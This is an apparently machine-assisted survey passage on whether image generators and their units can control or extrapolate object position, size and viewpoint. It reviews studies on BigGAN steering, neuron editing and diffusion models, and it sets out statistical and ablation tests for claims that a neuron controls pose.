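BigGAN most often places an object's centre in the middle of the frame. By moving the code along shift directions, Jahanian and colleagues could change the most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height, but larger steps gave unrealistic pictures. Zooming in or out by more than a factor of eight also reduced the quality. When they zoomed in on a Persian cat, it stopped growing however far they moved the code. When they zoomed out, it began to look unrealistic and then stopped shrinking. They could not rotate a pizza, even within the picture plane.

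They also learned a direction for "3D rotation", but its target was the flat picture tilted like a billboard. Tilting a picture reveals none of the object's hidden surfaces, so even a perfect match would not show that BigGAN can draw an object from a new side. The generated pictures also didn't reach the requested tilt.

To find out whether the training photographs set these limits, Jahanian and colleagues compared 100 classes of object. For each class they measured how widely sizes and positions varied in the photographs, and how far the average size or position moved between the two ends of the path. The correlations between the two were:

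| | Sideways shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved path | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Laptops appear at many sizes in the training photographs, and BigGAN could change their size a lot. Robins vary less in size and were harder to resize. Squaring the correlations for zoom shows that variation in the photographs accounts for only about 14 per cent of the differences between classes on the straight path and 36 per cent on the curved one. A robin at an unusual size is not necessarily an extrapolation, because BigGAN has also learned from pictures in which other animals appear large and may be combining a familiar size with a familiar bird.

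A correlation across classes can have other causes, so Jahanian and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained three small GANs on handwritten digits. They trained the first on the original digits and the second on those digits plus shifted, resized and rotated copies. For the third, they trained the generator and the direction w together on the altered copies, with a penalty when a step along w didn't match the edited picture. The second GAN followed the intended transformations more closely than the first, and the third did best. Without the copies, large steps made digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another.

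This supports the claim that training data limits what a direction can do. But the experiment added the missing sizes and angles to the training data, so it widened the trained range and provides little evidence about whether generators can go beyond that range. The improvement did not carry over to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where none of the three versions produced realistic transformations and joint training was the worst.

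### Editing every unit by a measured amount

*Out-of-Sample Extrapolation with Neuron Editing* (Amodio, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) changes all the units in one layer, each by an amount measured on other data.

Their picture experiment uses three sets of faces: men with black hair (the source), men with blond hair (the target) and women with black hair. They trained an autoencoder to redraw all three sets, then froze its weights. For each unit in a middle layer, they computed the percentiles of its activation over the source pictures, p₀ to p₁₀₀, and over the target pictures, q₀ to q₁₀₀. An activation a that lies between pⱼ and pⱼ₊₁ becomes

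a′ = qⱼ + (qⱼ₊₁ − qⱼ) × (a − pⱼ) / (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ)

Suppose a unit's 40th and 41st percentile activations are 0.4 and 0.6 for black-haired men, and 1.4 and 1.8 for blond men. An activation of 0.5 is halfway between the first two values, so it becomes 1.6, halfway between the second two. The method then applies the same rule to the women's activations, and the decoder generates an image from the result. Units with similar activations in both groups of men change little, which can preserve the rest of the face.

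In the published examples, applying the percentile rule to the autoencoder's units turned the women's hair blond and left their faces mostly intact. Three kinds of GAN trained to convert black-haired men into blond men did worse on women, often altering the face or failing to change the hair. Applying the same rule to principal components instead of units also failed. The autoencoder's training images included women and blond hair but no blond women, so the combination was new.

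Amodio and colleagues obtained stronger evidence with blood cells from leukaemia patients, because they could compare their predictions with true results, which they did not have for the blond women. They measured the effect of one drug on untreated cells, applied the corresponding edit to cells that had received another drug, and compared the prediction with real cells that had received both drugs. Across the 41 measured properties, neuron editing predicted the average change better than a GAN and preserved more of the variation between cells.

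The method was not tested on pose, and it has a particular weakness with viewpoint. For example, the activations of two units might be the cosine and sine of a chair's azimuth. If the source pictures cover all azimuths evenly and the target pictures show the same chairs turned by 30 degrees, the target pictures also cover all azimuths evenly. Each unit then has the same percentiles in both sets, so the rule changes nothing. For the rule to have an effect, the two sets would have to cover different parts of the circle, such as front views in one and profiles in the other. The rule also treats each unit separately, while a turn around the full circle requires coordinated changes to at least two units.

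### Moving activations across the picture

Gallagher, Tang and Tu (2015), in *What Happened to My Dog in That Network*, learned where activations move when an object rotates, grows or shifts, rather than changing how strongly a unit responds. They worked with AlexNet, the recognition network described earlier, and used a separate network to turn its activations back into pictures.

They selected 91 photographs with a large central object and rotated the object to 72 starting angles. For each angle they made a second picture with the object turned a further 10 degrees, which gave 6,552 pairs. They then compared AlexNet's activations for the two pictures in each pair to estimate how far the activations at each position had moved horizontally and vertically. The five convolutional layers together have 4,261 positions, so each pair yields 8,522 numbers, which they call a feature flow.

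Principal component analysis reduced these flows to an average pattern and ten others. To cover different angles, Gallagher and colleagues let the weight of each pattern depend on the angle Δθ as

a + b(Δθ/10) + c(Δθ/10)²

and found the 33 coefficients by least squares from 39,312 pairs with rotations of 10 to 60 degrees. The result is a formula that gives a flow for any requested angle. To rotate a new photograph by 30 degrees, they computed its activations, moved them according to the formula, and converted them back into a picture. They repeated the procedure for scaling and translation.

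The example pictures show the expected rotations, shifts and changes of size. In the last convolutional layer, the moved activations differed from those for an actually transformed photograph by a mean of 0.46 for an enlargement of 1.3 and 1.04 for a shift of 30 pixels. These values are hard to judge without the same figures for unmoved activations.

The formula gives the same flow for every photograph. This is reasonable for transformations in the picture plane but not for a change of viewpoint, because one flow could not fit both a chair and a car. Even an in-plane rotation should also move activations from one channel to another, as with InceptionV1's curve detectors, and a flow doesn't do this.

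Gallagher and colleagues ran one test of whether their method could recognise, rather than produce, rotations larger than those in training. The method used the flow between two pictures to classify whether an object had turned by more or less than 60 degrees, after training that included no rotation above 60. It was right for 74 per cent of 1,600 new pairs. A network trained directly on the task reached 64 per cent with 2,500 labelled pairs and 96 per cent with 30,000, but Gallagher and colleagues' method had already used 39,312 pairs with smaller rotations. They don't report how many of the test pairs were above 60 degrees, so the score that guessing would achieve is unclear.

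They also used the flows to alter activations while training AlexNet further, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.15 to 60.52 per cent. Part of this small gain may come from the five extra rounds of training, which the original network used for comparison did not have.

### Withheld sizes and angles in diffusion models

Researchers have recently returned to changing the input, now using diffusion models and precise measurements. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of simple shapes. The network receives the requested radius, position or angle as a number, and a program measures the actual value in the generated picture.

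| Property | Values in training | Correct between trained values | Correct outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |

The networks reliably produced sizes up to about 4 pixels above the trained range and 2 pixels below it, but failed at radii of 27 pixels or more. When asked to place a circle too far from the centre, they sometimes drew several circles. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference outside the trained range. Using a much larger network also made no clear difference there for size or rotation.

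Rotation gave the most variable results. Sethi and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. Four drew the arrow correctly at every withheld angle, with average errors below 2 degrees. Three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three were off by more than 30 degrees on average, with the largest errors near 0 degrees, the angle furthest from the training data. Anyone who trained only one network could have concluded that such models extrapolate rotation perfectly or that they can't do it.

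The withheld angles form a 90-degree gap in a circle, so each lies within 45 degrees of a trained angle. This may be why rotation was the only property for which some networks made no errors. Accuracy also depended on the form of the input. Networks that received the sine and cosine through a simple learned layer, much as the chair generator does, were correct for 68 per cent of withheld angles, compared with 27 and 38 per cent for two more elaborate encodings.

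The architecture also mattered. A U-Net of about the same size scored only 11.2 per cent on rotation. A network that always drew the nearest trained angle would get the same score, because a drawing counts as correct if it is within 5 degrees, and 10 of the 89 withheld angles are that close to the trained range. The matching score doesn't prove that the U-Net did this.

Networks combined two properties in new ways much more easily than they went beyond the training range of one. Sethi and colleagues trained networks on 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the combinations of position and rotation, or of position and size, and tested them on the rest.

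| Combinations in training | Correct rotation | Correct size |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 46.3% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| 75% | 100% | 99.7% |

Every individual value appeared in training, so the failures at 25 per cent were failures to combine familiar values. In a related test with colours and shapes, showing more combinations helped even when the total number of pictures stayed the same, but showing more pictures of each combination didn't. This is consistent with the chair generator, which needed training on many chairs seen from all sides before it could generate the other views of a chair seen in training from only one side.

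Requesting one property outside its trained range could also make the other wrong. When the position was out of range, networks drew the correct size in only 8.9 per cent of cases, even though those sizes had appeared in training. When the rotation was out of range, networks always drew the position correctly but never the rotation. These networks had trained on a small set of angles instead of every degree, which may explain why they did worse than the arrow networks.

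Two other studies withheld combinations from image generators during training, though not combinations of object and pose. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also found that diffusion models fail more often as researchers withhold more combinations, including in scenes with more realistic objects. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trained generators on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. Success on the other four was associated with a training goal based on continuous values, as in diffusion, and a complete description of each training picture. The chair generator had both, since it learned from pixel errors and received every property as an input.

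These studies all test flat shapes or properties such as hair colour. None tests whether a current diffusion model can generate a side of a 3D object that was missing from its training images, so the older chair experiments are still the more direct evidence on viewpoint.

### Views absent from the input

In more recent work on reconstructing scenes from photographs, "unseen" views are those missing from the input pictures, though not necessarily from training. *PlückeRF* (2025) reports results for chairs and cars from angles at least 90 degrees away from both input pictures, so the system must infer a side that neither picture shows. Because it has trained on many other chairs and cars, this is close to the chair generator's task of completing one chair with the help of others.

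*PixGR* (2026) examines camera positions beyond those covered by the input photographs. Systems trained to predict one correct answer tend to blur the regions that the photographs don't show. Earlier generative systems give sharper pictures but distort shapes or lose objects, such as a street lamp. The camera positions are new relative to the input, but similar camera movements may or may not have occurred in training.

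*One View Is Enough* (2026) makes this distinction explicit for a system that generates a new view from a single photograph. The median camera rotation was 7.3 degrees in its training data but only 2.1 and 5.6 degrees in the two standard test sets, so the tests stay within the trained range of movement. Still, quality fell steadily as less of the requested view was visible in the source photograph.

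### When nobody knows what the data lacks

Sethi and colleagues point out that when a large text-to-image model's training data is hidden, a good score can't show whether the model generalised or retrieved familiar patterns. They tried eight such models and found that none followed the requested size of an object. This failure is informative whatever the training data contained.

Outsiders often can't inspect a generator's training data. Jahanian, Puig and colleagues (2021) noted in *Generative Models as a Data Source for Multiview Representation Learning* that people increasingly share trained generators without the training images.

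Access to the training data would only partly solve the problem. Suppose someone inspects a random sample of 100,000 pictures from a collection of two billion and finds no armchair from directly behind. If the share of such pictures is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 100,000. The collection could therefore still contain some 60,000 of them. Searching the whole collection automatically would avoid the sampling problem, but it requires a program that recognises both the object and its pose, and such programs are least reliable on unusual views.

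It is also unclear what should count as absent. A training set with no photograph of that armchair from behind may still contain similar armchairs from behind, its mirror image from the other side, or a drawing of its back. Photographing a newly designed chair guarantees that the object is new to the model, but the model will have seen other chairs from the same viewpoint, so this again tests whether it can combine a familiar viewpoint with a new object.

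Training from scratch on a known set of pictures avoids most of these difficulties, which is why the clearest results come from rendered chairs, circles and arrows. However, a network trained on 809 chairs may generalise less well than one trained on billions of photographs. Running the equivalent experiment at that scale currently requires removing a viewpoint from the data and retraining the whole model.

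## How can the claim that a neuron controls viewpoint be tested?

If a chair turns in a row of pictures as someone raises one unit, the unit seems to control viewpoint. But the experimenter may have picked the best of a thousand units, pushed the unit far beyond its normal activation, or mistaken a narrowing chair for a turning one. The following tests exclude such explanations and run from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

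1. The unit's activation varies with pose. It therefore encodes pose, but changing it may do nothing.
2. Changing the unit changes the pose, which shows control in at least one picture.
3. The change is graded and holds across objects.
4. Other properties stay fixed, so the unit is not entangled.
5. Removing the unit impairs the generator's control of pose, so the generator relies on it in normal use.
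6. Matched control units do not have the same effects.

The order is only a guide. For example, a unit with an exact duplicate can control pose even if removing it changes nothing. One unit cannot represent a full turn, so a test for azimuth should cover only part of the circle or treat a pair of units as the candidate.

### A search through 1,024 units

Suppose someone looks for zoom units among the 1,024 units in the chair generator's FC4 layer. They generate 200 pictures with random zoom values and calculate the correlation between each unit's activation and the zoom. A unit unrelated to zoom has about a 1 per cent chance of showing a correlation above 0.18 or below -0.18. Even if none of the units were related to zoom, about ten would pass this threshold.

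The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of units, giving 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. This raises the required correlation to 0.31 and limits the chance that at least one unrelated unit passes to at most 1 per cent. Another option is to keep the lower threshold and repeat the test on new chairs.

| Test | Correlation needed | Unrelated units expected to pass |
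|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent level | 0.18 | 10 |
| Corrected level | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 per cent level, repeated on 200 pictures of new chairs | 0.18 both times | 0.1 |

Testing on new chairs also reveals a problem that the correction does not address. If nine of the ten chairs in the first set have arms, a unit that follows zoom only in armchairs can easily pass the test, and more pictures of the same ten chairs would not reveal this. Ding guarded against the problem by using all views of a scene either to fit the probes or to test them, never both. Ding also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole scenes instead of single pictures, because 14 views of one scene are not independent.

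A statistically significant correlation can be tiny. With 10,000 pictures, the corrected significance threshold falls to a correlation of 0.044, which corresponds to 0.2 per cent of the variance in a unit's activation. Every FC4 unit can receive the zoom input, so with enough pictures a large part of the layer might pass the threshold. The size of the correlation is more useful than its significance for choosing candidates.

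If an experimenter raises the activation of each of the 1,024 units in turn and picks the one that seems to enlarge the chair most, its effect will usually look weaker on other chairs. The experimenter should therefore choose the unit using one set of chairs and measure its effect on another.

### Measuring pose in a generated picture

A test has to measure the pose in the generated image, because the generator may not draw what was requested. Size is the easiest property to measure if the object stands out from its background, but it requires both width and height, because area alone can't distinguish enlarging from stretching. Enlarging a chair by a factor of 1.2 multiplies its area by 1.44, and so does stretching it sideways by a factor of 1.44.

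Viewpoint can be measured with an independent pose estimator, a network that predicts the camera's angles from a picture, as Lu and colleagues did for azimuth. An estimator outputs angles for any picture, even a shapeless smear, and it may confuse the front of an object with the back. If it made this 180-degree mistake in 5 per cent of pictures and was otherwise perfect, the mean error would be 9 degrees even if the generator had drawn every view correctly. Running the estimator on renders with known angles reveals such errors, especially if some renders have the blur and distortions typical of the generator.

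The estimator also has to be independent of the edit. When Ding used a probe to steer PixArt-α, the camera did not move, but anyone checking the result with the same probe would have concluded that the edit had worked.

If the experimenter has a 3D model of the object, they can instead render it from many known camera angles and take the angle of the render most similar to the edited picture. Ding measured the edited pictures this way. The precision depends on the spacing of the renders. If they are 10 degrees apart, a turn of 4 degrees is measured as no turn. Every picture also has a nearest render, even one that overlays two different views, and a change of colour or lighting can affect which render is nearest. The experimenter should therefore report how close the match was. If neighbouring renders typically differ by 50 on some scale and the edited picture differs from its best match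 by 400, the angle means very little. This method can't be used for most pictures from a GAN because nobody has a 3D model of the object.

Human raters immediately notice when an image no longer shows a coherent chair. They are less reliable at estimating how many degrees a chair has turned, and can mistake a narrower chair for a rotated one. Their expectations can also affect their answers, so they should not know which image was edited, and should see edits to comparison neurons mixed in with the others. They should also be able to answer that an image shows no recognisable object.

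People disagree even on simpler questions. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed raters the image regions that most activated a unit and asked whether another person's description fitted them. They accepted 91 per cent of descriptions for the top convolutional layer of AlexNet, but 76 to 83 per cent for the layers below.

Distorted pictures are a problem for all of these methods. Leaving them out makes a unit look better than it is, because the pictures that remain are the ones in which the edit worked. Counting the distorted pictures as failures is fairer.

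### A reliable effect without side effects

A test of a unit should stay within the unit's normal range of activation. If a unit thought to control zoom varies between 0 and 3 when the generator draws ordinary requests, its effect at 25 is weak evidence of its normal role. An experimenter could instead set it to 0, 1, 2 and 3 on about 50 new chairs and measure their size each time. If every step enlarges every chair by 9 to 11 per cent, the unit is a dependable zoom control. The spread matters as much as the average, because an average of 10 per cent could also come from a unit that shrinks some chairs by 20 per cent and enlarges others by 40.

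To compare side effects fairly, the experimenter should adjust each candidate until it produces the same enlargement, then measure how much the tilt, position, azimuth, colour and shape have changed. Wu and colleagues' side-effect score for style channels equalises the main effect in this way, but it would also need to include measures of pose.

### What happens when a unit is removed

Researchers remove a unit by fixing its activation, usually at zero, so that it no longer depends on the input. Most evidence about what removing a unit shows comes from recognition networks and concerns categories, not pose.

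In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used the selectivity formula given earlier for viewpoint to score how strongly each unit preferred one category, then removed units and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but they did not test units selective for features such as orientation.

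In reply, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy in each category. Removing a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing another unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

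With 365 categories, the largest drop in accuracy would look impressive for almost any edit, so Zhou and colleagues also measured the largest drop after removing random directions. It was smaller than for single units. When they removed the ten most informative units for a category, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. The two papers agree about overall accuracy, but the reply shows that this average can hide a unit's specialised role.

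For a zoom unit, the right measurement is therefore how well the generator follows a zoom request, not the average error of its pictures. Suppose removing either of two units gives the following heights for a chair, in pixels:

| | Zoom of 100% requested | Zoom of 135% requested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact generator | 80 | 108 | 1.35 |
| Unit A removed | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
| Unit B removed | 60 | 81 | 1.35 |

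Removing unit B shrinks the chair, but the generator still zooms exactly as requested. Only removing unit A impairs control of zoom.

The value at which the unit is fixed matters too. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. If a zoom unit is zero for a chair of normal size, fixing it at zero is like requesting normal size every time, and fixing it at its average is like requesting a moderate enlargement. Either way, if the generator relies on this unit, the chair's size should depend less on the requested zoom.

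If removing a unit has no effect, the unit may still matter. Suppose two FC4 units, a and b, both rise to 1 when the user requests a large chair, and a unit in the next layer draws a leg at its normal position with strength ReLU(1 − a − b). Either a or b is enough to suppress the leg at that position, so removing one changes nothing, but removing both makes the leg reappear there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this kind of redundancy as a reason to distrust the removal of single units. They add that removal only shows what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit, not whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

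They therefore changed the training by adding the term −α × (average selectivity) to the quantity that training minimises. A negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing roughly 2 per cent in accuracy. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved to mixtures of units. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

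An equivalent experiment on the chair generator would penalise FC4 units for following the zoom input and then measure whether the generator can still zoom. If it can, zooming does not require single zoom units. However, the results for categories may not carry over to pose. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units strongly tuned to orientation harmed recognition more than removing weakly tuned ones.

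### Matched controls

A large enough change to almost any unit will alter the picture. Control units should therefore have a similar average activation and spread to the candidate, and the experimenter should adjust the edits so that they change the picture by a similar amount overall. If the candidate changes the chair's size more than any of 99 controls does, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100, provided the experimenter chose the candidate using different chairs from those in the test. Ding's edits to PixArt-α had such controls.

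### Single units against rotated axes

Comparing a unit with control units shows whether it differs from other single units, but not whether single units differ from mixtures of units. Suppose one unit's activation, z, sets zoom and another's, t, sets tilt. Turning the two axes by 45 degrees gives the new values (z + t)/√2 and (t − z)/√2. A later layer could recover z and t from these, but changing either new value changes both zoom and tilt.

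Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after training the network on photographs of places. They matched channels to labelled concepts by overlap, as in the later *GAN Dissection*, and counted the different concepts that had a matching channel. A random rotation reduced this count by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and the network then recognises places exactly as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found a significant drop in other versions of AlexNet too.

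Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, reported what looks like the opposite. They scored each unit in a layer of ResNet50 by how similar the five pictures that most activated it were to one another. They then grouped the layer's activations with K-means clustering and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than single units.

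The two results don't conflict, because Bau and colleagues compared units to random directions, while Klindt and colleagues compared them to directions fitted to the data. Units can be better than random mixtures but worse than well-chosen ones. In another experiment that supports this reading, Klindt and colleagues added the activations of every pair of units in the layer, and most of the sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair.

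The advantage of the fitted directions is harder to interpret. K-means groups pictures with similar activations, which is close to what the score measures. In untrained networks, Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between fitted directions and units, so the gap can arise without learning.

Neither experiment studied pose. The labels in *Network Dissection* don't distinguish positions such as "left" and "top". A zoom unit might also do badly on Klindt and colleagues' score, because it would respond to large objects of any kind, which can look very different from one another in pictures.

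The chair generator would allow a more direct test. The experimenter would rotate the 1,024 axes of FC4 at random, move along each new axis, and compare the one that best controls zoom with the best single unit. If a single unit carries all of the zoom, each rotated axis typically contains only 1/√1,024, or about 3 per cent, of that unit's direction, and even the best one contains about 10 per cent, so the single unit should control zoom much better. If zoom is spread over hundreds of units in no particular pattern, the best unit will do no better than the best rotated axis. However, moving along a rotated axis can push some units below zero, which never happens after ReLU, so rotated axes may do badly simply because the activations are unnatural.

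### Pictures that maximise a unit

Researchers often try to learn what a unit in a recognition network does through feature visualisation, which searches for a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Feucht and Bau trace the method to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan. A picture that looks like a car from the side suggests that the unit detects side views, but doesn't prove it.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the pictures produced by feature visualisation can mislead. They altered a network so that feature visualisation produced patterns of their choice, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer look almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

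Geirhos and colleagues also found reasons for doubt in ordinary research networks, which nobody is likely to have tampered with. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the activations for a synthetic picture of a category differed from those for real photographs of that category about as much as the activations for photographs of other categories did. Three ResNets also contained channels that were inactive for every picture in the ImageNet training set. These channels played no part in recognising those pictures, but their visualisations still looked ordinary.

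They also proved that, for most kinds of function, the inputs that give the highest and lowest activations do not determine the activations in between. For example, two units might both have an activation of 0 for a frontal view and 1 for a side view, but at 45 degrees one could be at 0.5 and the other at 0.02. The first unit follows azimuth over the whole range, while the second detects only side views, yet both could have the same visualisation.

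Geirhos and colleagues think feature visualisation can still be useful. It can suggest which neurons may be tuned to pose, but confirming this requires measuring their activations for many real views. Feature visualisation is less important in a generator, where the experimenter can change a unit and see what it does.

### Checking a view that was absent from training

If a unit supposedly produces a view that was absent from training, the experimenter also has to rule out copying. This requires a true image t of the withheld view. Let g be the generated picture and n the training picture most similar to t. If

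‖g − t‖² < ‖n − t‖²

the generator has come closer to the truth than any whole training picture could. This is a strict comparison, because the generator had no access to t when it drew g, while the experimenter used t to find n. If the inequality fails and g is almost identical to some training picture, copying is the likely explanation.

Squared error favours blur. Suppose a pixel is 1 if the chair has an arm and 0 if it has none, and both are equally likely. Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey, 0.5, always gives 0.25. A blurred average can therefore have a lower error than every copy without showing a convincing chair, so the comparison should also include an average or blend of several similar training objects, as in the chair generator's nearest-neighbour baseline.

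Copying can also be hard to detect. If a network copies a chair leg two pixels wide and moves it by two pixels, the copy doesn't overlap with the original. A good search for copies has to allow for shifts, changes of size and parts taken from different pictures.

Low error on the training pictures doesn't show whether a neuron controls viewpoint. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two networks on 1,000 car models, one with random transformations of the pictures and one without. The network trained without them reproduced the cars more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.00066 against 0.00118. But it failed to produce a smooth transition when the researchers blended the identity inputs of two cars, which suggests that it had learned the individual cars better and their common features less well.

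The experimenter can easily get the true image of a rendered object by holding back some of the renders, but someone has to photograph a real object from the withheld side. A car that a GAN invented from a random code has no true rear view, so a test can establish only that the generated rear is plausible and consistent with the front. Even a true image is a limited test when the new view reveals hidden surfaces. A chair known only from the front could have a solid or a slatted back, so the experimenter should measure errors of pose separately from errors of detail.

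A correct picture of an unseen view does not show that a particular unit produced it. To test whether the chair generator's zoom unit helps draw chairs below the trained zoom range, the experimenter can request a zoom of 80 per cent while holding the unit at its value for 100 per cent. If the chair still shrinks to 80 per cent, the generator does not need this unit to draw the smaller size. If the chair stays at 100 per cent, and still shrinks when matched control units are held fixed instead, the unit is necessary.

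### How the main studies score

The table covers studies of position, size or viewpoint. It leaves out the channels for trees and doors in *GAN Dissection* and those for hair and smiles in *StyleSpace Analysis*, because neither study tested whether these channels control pose. "Pictures" means the evidence is example images without measurements.

| Study and candidate | Activation varies with pose | Changing it changes pose | Graded and across objects | Other properties fixed | Removal impairs pose control | Matched controls |
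|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, zoom and rotation units | Not reported | Pictures | Graded in pictures; number of chairs not reported | Not measured | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, azimuth unit for faces | Yes, with a break at 0° | Pictures | Smooth sweep described only in the preprint | Pictures | Not reported | Only a unit in an ordinarily trained network |
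| *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, zoom and shift directions | Not reported | Yes, measured with an object detector | Measured on 100 classes | Partly: zoom also moved objects | Not reported | Random directions, in pictures |
| Chen and colleagues, outline and depth in Stable Diffusion | Yes | Yes, for position and depth | Several pictures; grading not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Untrained network, for the probe only |
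| Surkov and colleagues, groups of pose features | Not reported | Closer to the prompt; angle not measured | 20 examples | Only overall change measured | Not reported | Groups of neurons and whole activations |
| Ding, viewing-direction plane in PixArt-α | Yes, on new scenes | No: 1.9° when 90° was requested | Not applicable | No: material and shadows changed | Impairs decoding in later blocks; effect on the drawn view not reported | Yes |
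| Wang and colleagues, units that vary as a mug turns | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Impairs recognition of mugs; pose not tested | Random units, not matched for activity |
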